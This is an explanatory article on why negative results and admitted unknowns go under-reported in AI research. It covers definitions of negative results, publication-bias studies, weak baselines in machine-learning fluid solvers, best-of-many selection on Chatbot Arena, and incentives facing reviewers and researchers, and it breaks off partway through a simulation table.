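# Negative Results and Admitted Unknowns in AI Research: Why Failures Are Under-Reported and What Would Change That

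## What counts as a negative result or an admitted unknown in AI research?

A negative result in artificial intelligence (AI) research is a finding that a method or model does not work, or an effect does not appear, as people hoped or claimed. An admitted unknown is an explicit statement that researchers did not test something, or that their tests cannot settle it. Since at least the 1950s, critics in other sciences have worried about publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish their successes and leave other results unpublished. Some AI researchers now make the same complaint about their own field. Judging this complaint requires care with terms, because people in AI call several different things "negative".

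### How AI findings reach the public

AI researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, where other researchers review short papers and a programme committee accepts or rejects them. One of the largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS. Its main-track handbook limits the main text to nine pages and requires authors to remove their names and complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics (NeurIPS, 2026). The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, accepted a similar share, 4,089 of 16,092, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). A few journals review papers all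 year round, and NeurIPS (2026) has room for 88 of their papers at its December meeting.

Authors do not have to wait for any of this. They can post a preprint, a version of the paper that reviewers have not judged, and many do so before a conference has decided. The preprint can stay online permanently even if the paper is rejected. So if reports of failure are missing from the literature, rejection by reviewers cannot be the whole reason, and some of those reports were never written.

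Papers and preprints consist largely of scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems, and the best published score is the record, or "state of the art". A record is easy to check and announce, but it is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) distinguishes benchmark progress (a better score under a fixed dataset and protocol), method progress (a better technique under stated conditions), and problem progress (a better grasp or solution of the real task). A higher score can be evidence of method or problem progress, but it can also come from more computing power or from tuning to the test.

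Companies can also report failures and unknowns in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and limits. Firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish one when they release a model. The firm decides what goes into the card, and no conference or journal reviewer has to approve it, so any gap is the firm's own choice or oversight.

### The usual null hypothesis

*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) gives the most exact definition of a negative result. It starts with the null hypothesis, the default assumption that an experiment tries to overturn. According to the paper, the null hypothesis in empirical machine learning is usually that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant subset of problems. A result is positive if the experiment allows the researcher to reject that assumption,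 and negative if it does not.

The words "significantly" and "relevant" in the definition leave room for choice. "Significantly" means the gap must be too large to attribute to chance, and "relevant" lets researchers choose which problems count. A method that fails on five benchmarks and succeeds on a sixth can count as a positive result if its inventors call only the sixth relevant.

Karl and colleagues divide negative results into new-method failures, where a proposed method does not beat existing ones, and existing-method failures, where an accepted method turns out to do worse than people believed. They think existing-method failures "arguably have a better standing" and are published more often, though they give no count. If they are right, the complaint that AI researchers under-report failures applies mostly to new methods.

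Researchers do sometimes publish the failures of new methods. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes a deepfake detector, a program for spotting fabricated video, with added components that analyse the frequencies in an image. The detector as first specified seemed to do worse than it should. It no longer did once the researchers changed the training recipe as a whole, but when they trained versions with and without the components on the same recipe, the components gave no detectable gain. Without these checks, the researchers could have wrongly concluded either that the components harmed the detector or that they improved it.

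*Negative Results in Computer Vision* (Borji, 2017) defines a negative result more loosely, as an outcome the researcher did not expect or a hypothesis that does not hold. This definition covers far more than methods that lose a comparison, but read literally, it also includes unexpected successes. NeurIPS now lets authors label a submission "Negative Results", but requires the main contribution to be an understanding of the failure.

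### One invented experiment, written up four ways

Suppose a team devises a training method, N, and compares it with an established method, E. The team trains the same model once with each method and scores both versions on three benchmarks of 1,000 questions. It runs E itself even though E's inventors have already published scores, which are the current records. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

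| Benchmark | E, published score | E, the team's own run | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Reading | 75.0 | 75.0 | 74.6 |
| Programming | 70.0 | 61.0 | 61.5 |

With 1,000 questions, two scores will differ somewhat by chance, depending on which questions the benchmark contains. The gap between N and the team's own run of E is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation only in mathematics. The thresholds, by the usual 95% standard and treating the two runs as independent, are about 3.4 points in mathematics, 3.8 in reading and 4.3 in programming.

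The team could write a paper on mathematics that reports 84.0 against 80.0, claims a record, and leaves out the other two benchmarks. Every number in it would be true. The paper would be fair if the team had said beforehand that N was meant for mathematics. If the team chose mathematics after seeing the table, the paper would show outcome reporting bias, which means reporting only the comparisons that came out well.

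The team could instead ask whether N is a better method in general and average the three benchmarks. N then scores 73.4 and E scores 72.0. The 1.4-point gap is within a margin of about 2.2, so the team cannot reject the usual null hypothesis. The same data now count as a new-method failure, and in a useful paper the team would go on to investigate why the gain is limited to mathematics.

A paper on E would report an existing-method failure and hardly mention N. It would report that E scored only 61.0 when someone else ran it, below the published score of 70.0 that may have led programmers to adopt it.

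The team trained each model only once, which the table does not show. The margins above account for luck in the questions, but training also starts from random numbers, and Karl and colleagues list the choice of random seed among the things that can change a score. A candid team would write that it cannot tell from a single run whether the four-point gain in mathematics would recur, and that it did not try N on larger models. These admitted unknowns do not need a paper of their own and could go into any of the papers just described, including the one that claims a record.

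### Results that fit the split badly

E's nine-point shortfall in programming is also a failed replication, because a second team repeated a published experiment and did not get the published result. Karl and colleagues count replication studies among failures of existing methods, which is right if E itself caused the shortfall. But the team may have installed the wrong version of the software.

It is hard to say how often human researchers fail to reproduce a result because of a fault in their own attempt, but there are some figures for AI agents. *RECLAIM* (2026) had agents built on four models try to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, then sorted 372 runs by outcome. The agents reproduced the claim in 72 runs. In another 76, they ran the experiment and got a number outside the permitted tolerance. The remaining 224 failed because of problems with the attempt, including 46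 in which the agent ran the wrong experiment, 38 in which it measured the wrong thing, and 24 in which it could not get the software to build. About a quarter of the 300 unsuccessful runs therefore produced a result that could count against the original claim, and even those results do not prove the claim false. The exact split should be treated with some caution because a language model assigned the labels and the researchers corrected 36 of them.

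*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) deals with this by sorting failures into three classes according to the quality of the work. The first is for flawed methods, such as a sample too small to detect anything. The second is for sound experiments with a negative outcome, including well-run trials that find no effect and carefully controlled replications that fail. The third is for cases where nobody can tell which of the first two applies. E's programming score would start in the third class and move only after somebody checked the team's software.

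The reading scores, 75.0 and 74.6, are a null result, which is a measurement that finds no clear difference between the conditions compared. It counts as a negative result under Karl and colleagues' definition because N did not win. Given the margin of error, N could still be three points better at reading than E or four points worse, so the result does not show that they are equal. A null result can also be welcome. A company testing whether its model helps amateurs plan a dangerous experiment better than a web search does hopes to find no clear difference, and has every reason to publish that result.

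Admitted unknowns are not negative results, because no experiment has tested a hypothesis. A reader can easily mistake an admitted unknown for a null result, or mistake silence for either. Looking and finding no clear difference provides evidence, even if weak, while not looking provides none. The *paper information checklist* that NeurIPS authors complete makes a related distinction in its question on limitations, where "NA" means that the paper has no limitations and "No" means that it has some but does not discuss them.

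### Bad news and negative findings

"Negative" thus has an everyday sense, bad news, and a statistical one, a failure to reject the null hypothesis. Results are often negative in only one of these senses. The drop from 70.0 to 61.0 is bad news about E, but it is statistically a positive finding, because the gap is well beyond chance and we can reject the assumption that E performs as its inventors reported. The reassuring safety test is good news, but statistically it is a null result.

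Proof that a model fails is bad news, but it is nearly always a positive result, because the researcher has found something, can show it to anyone who doubts it, and may be able to name it. A researcher whose new method doesn't beat existing ones has much less to show. People who say that AI researchers value reports of failure and people who say that they bury them may both be right, if the first group means models that fail and the second means ideas that did not work.

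Karl and colleagues cite two cases to show the value of negative results, and both involve existing methods failing. These are also two of the best-known findings in the field, so they show how much a negative result can achieve at best but don't indicate what an average one is worth.

The older case concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) gave such a network a task meant to be minimal. The first few values of a sequence determined the right answer, the rest were random noise, and the network had to remember one bit until the end. They trained a one-neuron network by gradient descent, the standard procedure, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the error. On longer sequences,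 training almost never succeeded. They themselves called these "negative experimental results".

Then they explained them. The neuron's activation a at each step depends on its activation at the step before, through a weight w and a squashing function f. The effect of the starting activation on the activation at step t is therefore a product with one factor for every step in between:

∂a_t / ∂a_0 = w f′(a_0) × w f′(a_1) × … × w f′(a_{t−1})

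To protect its stored bit from noise, the network must stay where each of these factors is smaller than 1 in magnitude. Their product then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, which is known as the vanishing gradient. If each factor is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the original signal remains after 100 steps. A network of this type can store information robustly or learn efficiently by gradient descent, but not both.

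Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed a network to address the problem. Special units pass the error signal back at constant size, and the network could learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Karl and colleagues trace this design to the 1994 paper, which slightly oversimplifies the history, because the failure that led to the design was discovered earlier. The summary of *Long Short-Term Memory* starts from an analysis that Hochreiter made in 1991, and Schmidhuber, writing for Serious Science, says that it was in Hochreiter's diploma thesis.

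The other case is adversarial examples, which Karl and colleagues date to 2014 but which first appeared in a December 2013 preprint, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. In a test on handwritten digits, images altered for a particular network reduced its accuracy to zero, while random noise heavy enough to make the digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified. Other networks also misclassified many of the altered images, including some networks trained on entirely separate data.

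Szegedy and colleagues had found a failure mode, a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong, rather than a new method that lost a comparison. Others could start work on it at once. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the failure was caused by the networks' largely linear behaviour. They also gave a much faster way to produce the altered images, and training a network on them lowered its error on ordinary test images of digits. An active research field grew up around the problem. The first paper also contained an admitted unknown, since Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur and left the question to later research.

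## How many negative results go unpublished?

Nobody knows how many negative results AI researchers leave unpublished, because an abandoned experiment usually leaves no public record. A team can train a model, find that it does worse than the baseline, and delete it without telling anyone. Medical researchers enter many clinical trials in a public register before the results are in, so anyone can check later which trials led to a paper. AI researchers rarely register their experiments.

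Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, described a worst case in which every effect psychologists look for is imaginary. With the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of their studies would still seem to find something by chance. If journals printed only those studies, every published finding would be wrong, and the other 95% of studies would sit in file drawers. Rosenthal called this view extreme and did not present it as an estimate. He could not tell how many studies went unpublished, so he calculated how many hidden null results it would take to undermine a published conclusion.

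### Following a known set of studies

To count unpublished studies, researchers need a complete list of the studies that were run. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found one in the archive of TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. TESS peer-reviews proposals from social scientists, accepts fewer than a quarter of them, and requires each study to be large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect. The unpublished studies in the archive are therefore unlikely to be much worse than the published ones.

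Franco and colleagues traced 221 studies from 2002 to 2012, partly by emailing the researchers behind more than 100 studies they could not find online. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if all or most went unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
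| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |

Of the 48 null results, 38 (79%) went unpublished, compared with 38% of the strong results. Most of those 38 never reached an editor, because researchers didn't write up 31 of them. Researchers published the null results they wrote up about as often as the strong ones (10 of 17, compared with 56 of 87). This doesn't rule out editorial bias against null results, because 17 papers is a small sample and researchers may have written up only their most publishable null results.

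Twenty-six researchers who had dropped a null result explained why in some detail. Fifteen believed the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had given priority to other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Null results can therefore go unpublished without any journal rejecting them, because researchers who expect a rejection may not submit.

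Franco and colleagues suspect the bias is at least as strong elsewhere in social science, because a researcher who spent months winning a TESS grant has more reason to get a publication out of it than one who used existing data. If that is right, the experiments most likely to go unpublished should be those that take little effort, which include many in machine learning.

The proportion can change, though. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* repeats the original study on TESS projects that began after it, and finds that researchers still leave insignificant results unwritten, but that the tendency is substantially smaller than in the previous decade. The later projects coincide with a movement for more open science, which may or may not explain the improvement.

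### Counting the successes in print

Without a complete list of studies, researchers can still measure what share of published papers report success. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, randomly sampled journal papers whose authors said they had tested a hypothesis. Of the 2,434 papers, 84% reported full or partial support for the hypothesis. The share ranged from 70% in space science to 92% in psychology and psychiatry.

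Computer science was towards the lower end. The odds of a positive result were about twice those in space science, but the 95% interval ran from 0.95 to 4.4 times, so the difference could be due to chance. The figure is also weak evidence about AI, because Fanelli sampled journals, whereas AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and papers that introduce a new method often don't state a hypothesis explicitly.

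In a larger sample of over 4,600 papers, Fanelli (2011), in *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries*, found that the share of positive results grew by over 22% between 1990 and 2007. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* notes that this is a relative increase, from 70% of papers to 86%, and that the absolute number of negative results did not fall. Their share shrank as the literature grew.

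In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract information from about 100,000 political science articles published between 2010 and 2024. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts.

A high success rate does not prove that researchers are hiding failures, because they may be good at picking hypotheses. But statistical power, a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists, limits how much this skill can explain. If power is 80%, only about 80% of studies will come out positive even if every hypothesis is true. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* points out that psychology combines very high rates of positive results with notoriously low power, which good hypotheses alone cannot explain.

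In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses with 71 registered reports in psychology, which journals accept based on the question and design before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis in each paper had a positive result in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

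They think it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, along with the practices that produce false positives. Another explanation is that the two groups tested different kinds of hypothesis. A researcher may choose a registered report to repeat a finding she already doubts, or because she expects a null result and wants a guarantee of publication. Either choice would lower the success rate of registered reports even if no negative results went unpublished elsewhere. Nobody randomly assigned researchers to a format, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. But a difference in hypotheses can hardly account for the 96% success rate in ordinary papers, which would normally require statistical power of about 96% even if every hypothesis were true.

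Combining the two percentages probably overstates how many failures go unpublished, even in psychology. If ordinary psychology studies also succeed 44% of the time and journals print every success, there should be about 122 failures for every 96 successes. Only 4 are in print, so 97% of the failures would be missing, well above the 79% in the TESS archive. The estimate counts some published studies as missing, because researchers can turn a failure into a success by choosing which comparisons to report.

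### Machine learning for fluid equations

The best direct measurement in machine learning concerns this second route as much as the first. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined attempts to use machine learning to solve the partial differential equations that describe moving fluids. These equations relate how a quantity such as velocity changes over time to how it varies in space. Computers usually solve them approximately on a grid, and a finer grid is more accurate but slower. Researchers hope that a trained neural network can give an acceptable answer sooner.

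McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every paper that used machine learning to solve such an equation and compared its speed, or a stand-in for speed such as grid resolution, with that of a standard numerical method. They searched the publications of 258 researchers and all papers citing either of two key articles, and found 358 candidates, of which 82 qualified by April 2023. In 76 of the 82 (93%), the researchers said their method beat the standard one. In four they said it did worse, and in the other two the result was similar or varied.

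Next, McGreivy and Hakim checked whether the 76 victories were over a fair opponent. They required a comparison to meet two conditions:

- The two methods must be equally accurate or take equally long. Researchers often train a network on the output of a very accurate solver and then time it against that same solver. This is unfair because the solver would also run much faster on a coarser grid. By this kind of comparison, a solver could appear to be many times faster than itself.
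- The standard method must be an efficient one for the equation in question. Some standard methods are orders of magnitude slower than the best available.

Sixty of the 76 papers, or 79%, broke at least one of these rules and so had a weak baseline. Two more were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether a paper had broken a rule, they gave it the benefit of the doubt. They also emailed the papers' authors, received 15 replies about 23 papers, and changed seven entries in their tables as a result. Six of the replies disagreed with their verdicts.

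A method tested against a weak baseline may still be fast, so McGreivy and Hakim took ten of the papers and ran a stronger standard method on the same problem. The standard method did better in seven cases. The most cited paper in the review, on a network called the Fourier neural operator, reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times. The network took 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a solver on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. It was only about 7 times faster than a different solver that needed a 7 by 7 grid, even though the network ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran on a laptop. Another well-known network, DeepONet, was 24 times faster than its original baseline but about 10 times slower than the stronger one.

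Most of the ten papers were highly cited and addressed simple problems, so they don't show that 70% of all such methods lose. But at least seven failures of new methods were published as successes, so a search for unpublished results would have missed them.

### Evidence of selective reporting

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for failures that researchers had left out. From 400 papers that cited an influential article in the subfield, they selected the 232 whose abstracts described an experimental result as good or bad. Of these abstracts, 220 had only positive results, 12 had mixed results, and none had only negative results. The count covers only abstracts, so it misses any failures that researchers admitted later in their papers.

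McGreivy and Hakim ran a better test with physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs. They had left PINNs out of the 82 papers in their review because standard methods are known to be far faster at the kind of problem it covered. For the new test, they collected 60 PINN papers in which each team had run a standard solver to check its network's accuracy. The teams must have noticed the difference in speed, because the solver typically takes minutes at most, while a PINN takes hours or days.

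Of the 76 papers that claimed a favorable result, 61 gave the speed comparison in the abstract. Only 5 of the 60 PINN papers did so, and only 7 gave it anywhere in the paper. If researchers reported speed regardless of the result, the two groups should mention it about equally often.

This is persuasive because it identifies the omission in existing papers, without guessing about missing ones. Most of the 60 papers were about making PINNs faster, so their readers would want to know how much faster PINNs still needed to be, even if some researchers may have left out the comparison because everybody in the subfield already knew the result. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but no proof.

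The PINN result also affects how to interpret the 93%. The review included only papers that compared speeds, so a team whose method did worse and who didn't report the comparison would not appear among the 82. Some of these teams may have published papers without the comparison, while others may not have published at all. The review cannot separate the two groups.

### How far one subfield can stand for the rest

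The 79% figure probably does not apply to the rest of machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim trace part of the problem to conditions specific to their field, where machine learning researchers often lack expertise in numerical methods and numerical experts publish few benchmarks, so strong baselines are hard to find. In language or image research, the baseline is usually another machine learning model with a public score. A team can still tune that baseline badly, but it is less likely to overlook a better one.

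Selective reporting is more likely to extend beyond fluid research. McGreivy and Hakim blame it mainly on the freedom to decide what to report after seeing the results, combined with a preference for positive findings, and both exist in other fields. But this argument rests on causes rather than counts, and they say it is unclear whether the same faults affect even neighbouring problems such as the mechanics of solids. Comparable counts elsewhere in machine learning are scarce. Larger surveys of errors exist, including one by Kapoor and Narayanan, cited by McGreivy and Hakim, that gathered evidence on 294 papers across 17 fields. But those surveys cover faults such as test data leaking into training, and do not measure how many failures went unreported.

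### What happens when only successes appear

Readers can work out how far to trust positive results without knowing how many negative ones are missing. Suppose researchers test 1,000 new ideas, of which 10% work. Their tests detect 80% of the ideas that work and wrongly pass 5% of those that don't.

| | Ideas | Pass the test | Fail the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really work | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Do not work | 900 | 45 | 855 |

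If researchers publish every success and no failures, 125 papers appear and 45 of them are wrong, which is 36%. The general formula, where b is the share of ideas that work, d the chance of detecting one that does and f the chance of passing one that doesn't, is

false share of successes = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]

The share of published successes that are wrong depends on b, the base rate, as well as the 5% threshold, so it need not be close to 5%. If most tested hypotheses are false, many false ones will pass, even if nobody cheats or hides anything. Bird (2021), in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, uses this reasoning to argue that the many failed replications in social psychology and clinical medicine are consistent with high-quality science.

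In the example, 36% of the successes would still be wrong if researchers published all 875 failures, but publishing failures helps readers find out which successes to discard. Suppose other teams repeat all 125 successful experiments, with the same error rates. About 64 of the 80 real successes pass again, but only about 2 of the 45 false ones. A reader who sees every repetition can discard nearly all the false ideas, but would also doubt 16 real ones. If the failed repetitions stay unpublished, the same reader sees 125 successes and 66 confirmations, with no evidence against any of the 125 ideas.

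The 5% in this calculation is optimistic because it assumes a valid statistical test and a strong baseline. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes a common mistake in cross-validation, where researchers split their data into parts and repeatedly train on some and test on the rest. The training sets overlap, so the scores are not independent, and a test that assumes they are can make a chance difference look like a real gain. The proportion of studies with this mistake was uniformly high, regardless of the journal's prestige or its rules on rigour. Weak baselines and picking the best of many runs also let bad ideas pass. If these faults together raised the rate of false passes from 5% to 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 180 bad ideas would pass alongside the 80 good ones, and 69% of the published successes would be wrong.

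## Why does a new record pay better than a reported failure?

A researcher who sets a record is usually rewarded more than one who reports that a method failed, even if both worked equally hard and carefully. The gap starts when they choose a question and tends to widen at each later step. The team from the invented experiment, with its new method N and the established method E, can serve as an example.

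### Choosing a question

Instead of devising N, the team could, for example, have rerun E and several other well-known methods to test independently how they perform. Karl and colleagues think papers reporting such tests would greatly benefit the field, but say researchers rarely write them because a new method is much more likely to be published. They also suspect that people who have to publish regularly avoid speculative ideas and pick projects that are unlikely to end in a negative result. They give no counts to support these claims, and they admit that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results.

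Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) made a similar complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, objecting to papers that credited a new design with a gain that came from better tuning. Sculley and colleagues (2018) also argued, in *Winner's Curse?*, that experimental rigour had not kept up with the pace of new results, and partly blamed the field's incentives. Birhane and colleagues (2022) supplied some evidence in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and found that performance was the merit papers claimed most often. But they sampled only successful papers, so their results show what successful researchers advertise, which may differ from what reviewers reward.

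### The best of many tries

Once the team has N, it will probably train many versions. Each version that does badly is a small negative result, and the team gains nothing by reporting it. If the team tunes N twenty times and E only once, E is also a weak baseline. But picking the best of many tries inflates the score even when the baseline is strong.

Suppose a company tests 27 versions of a model, all equally good, and chance moves each score up or down independently with a standard deviation of σ. The average of the 27 scores will be close to the true value, but the best score will on average be about 2.0σ above it. With 10 versions the expected excess is 1.5σ, and with 50 it is 2.2σ. A company that publishes only the best score therefore reports an improvement that doesn't exist, even without faking any numbers.

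The figure of 27 comes from a real case in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which investigated Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model, much like a chess rating. The paper examined comparisons collected from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. The site's operators publish ratings only for publicly available models, so a company can test many variants, release the one with the highest rating, and leave the others unreported.

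To see how much two ratings can differ by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. This is correct, but the problem remains because a company with many private tries can choose a score that is high by chance.

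The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave two figures that are hard to reconcile: about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers let the variants differ, and estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

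The best-of-many calculation gives a rough check on both. If the margins on the identical copies are 95% intervals, the standard error of each rating was about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points. LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points. Both gains are far below 100 points, but a gap of only 17 points was enough to put the identical copies several places apart.

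The remaining disagreement is about variants that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the simulation, argues that a benchmark is supposed to help a company find its best model, so only the part of the gain due to chance is a fault. That seems fair, as long as "best" means more than "best liked by the people who vote on this site". Singh and colleagues have some evidence that the two can differ. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't carry over to human votes.

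LMArena also says that the part of the gain due to chance fades as people cast new votes after a release. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes were in. This helps people who look at the leaderboard later, but it does less for those who saw only the launch announcement. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs the leaderboard. They disagree about whether every developer could test privately. LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to all developers, while Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs.

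On other leaderboards, which use a fixed set of questions, extra tries help less because variants of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) finds that 27 such variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores move together.

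Yang and Chen also checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one developer's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to rule out chance, even assuming the developer had tested only one version. In one of the other three, chance could not be ruled out if the developer had tried as few as three versions. Much of the order on that leaderboard, and any credit a developer gets for moving up one place, therefore rests on differences that could be due to chance.

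### Writing up a failure

If N loses, the team has to decide whether the result is worth a paper. Most of the null results in the TESS archive were never written up. Qiu says that students and early-career researchers in image processing can be reluctant to report a negative result, particularly when they believe that a paper that doesn't set a record has little chance of being accepted.

A paper about the failure would also take more work. A small improvement over E is usually enough to publish a success, but if N loses, a reviewer will ask whether the team tuned it badly, made a coding error, or chose the wrong problems. Qiu says a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls than a small improvement does. The team would have to spend more time and computing power on a paper it expects to be harder to publish, when it could start on another method.

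*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) attributes the lack of reported failures in machine learning to both authors' reluctance and journals' selection, and notes that it is not easy to tell how much each contributes.

### What reviewers reward

Conference guidelines tell reviewers to judge a paper's significance, relevance and originality. These are hard to assess in the few weeks reviewers have, whereas comparing two scores takes a moment. According to Karl and colleagues, performance has therefore become a "measurable stand-in" for a paper's worth. They compare a reviewer who relies on performance to a machine learning model that decides from one noisy feature when many others are available.

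Whether a paper beats the record is a noisy signal of its value, but it can still be informative. Karl and colleagues agree that the average paper with an improvement over the record probably has more impact than the average paper without one. A reviewer who favours records will often pick the more useful paper, which may be one reason reviewers keep doing so.

There is some evidence that organisers consider it a problem when reviewers fault a paper for not beating the record. *LazyReview* (2025), a collection of shallow criticisms from reviews of language-processing papers, builds on 14 types of lazy objection listed in the field's reviewer guidelines, and failure to beat the record is one of them. The organisers probably listed it because reviewers raise it, but we can't tell from the guidelines how often.

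Most larger studies of peer review have not examined whether claiming a record helps a paper get accepted. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined 28,358 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews. Among papers with low or middling scores, those whose authors answered reviewers quickly and at length were more likely to be accepted. Of the borderline papers, 35.4% were accepted when the reviewers' comments were mainly positive in tone, and 18.8% when they were mainly negative. None of the study's ten research questions was about claimed records.

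*PaperScorer* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a paper's content. It describes models trained to predict acceptance from anonymised machine learning papers, which contain a limited amount of useful signal. If a record nearly guaranteed acceptance, these models should predict it well, because authors rarely hide their records.

Reviewers may still favour papers that report records. Karl and colleagues say that thousands of papers a month introduce methods that all seem to beat the previous best. If most submissions claim an improvement, we can't use that claim to tell accepted papers from rejected ones, even if a paper without it would almost never be accepted. A better test would give reviewers two versions of the same paper that differ only in whether the method beats the previous best.

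### What critics earn

The team could also write about E's nine-point shortfall in programming, but that carries a risk that reporting N's failure doesn't, because E's inventors may not welcome the paper and may be among its reviewers.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues collected cases of this kind in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025). They say that reviewers are often indifferent to a critique because they don't care about the work it criticises, and that a few oppose it because they are connected with that work. In one case, a researcher found that a new optimiser, a procedure for training networks, seemed better because it had been compared with a badly tuned baseline. He said publicly that the research community would not value a paper about it, and he described the error only on Twitter.

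Even critics who publish may get little attention. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a reply to a well-known paper on the altered images described earlier, has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. That figure is hard to interpret because the reply appeared in a small online journal. A fair test would compare its citations with those its author could have received for a paper of similar length on another topic. In another case, a method for representing documents has almost 14,000 citations, although one of its two inventors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

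Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some of their evidence is anecdotal and that there are probably two sides to each story. Several of them have written such critiques, so they know the difficulties firsthand but would also benefit from the new conference track they propose. Critics can also be wrong, and Schaeffer and colleagues mention a group that declared a defence against altered images ineffective, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim.

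### Selection without cheating

Hiring committees and funders see the papers a researcher has published, but not the failures the researcher didn't write up. The best figures on how much this list of papers matters come from outside AI. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites a study of evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, which found that new recruits had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. A longer list isn't necessarily worse, but a researcher who drops a failed project and starts another will often have a better chance of being hired or funded than one who spends a year finding out why the project failed.

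Smaldino and McElreath wanted to know what such a system would do to research methods if every researcher were honest. They simulated 100 laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false results. More effort slows a laboratory down. With effort e on a scale from 1 to 100, the chance that it starts a study at a given time step is

chance of starting = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Less effort lets more false ideas pass. If W is the chance of detecting an idea that works, then

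chance of passing an idea that does not work = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

As in the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, one new idea in ten is true and W starts at 0.8. Laboratories can always publish a positive result on a new idea but can never publish a negative one. The two formulas give the outcomes for a careful laboratory with an effort of 75 and a hasty one with an effort of 15.

| Per 100 time steps | Careful laboratory | Hasty laboratory |
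|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| True findings published | 5.0 | 6.1 |
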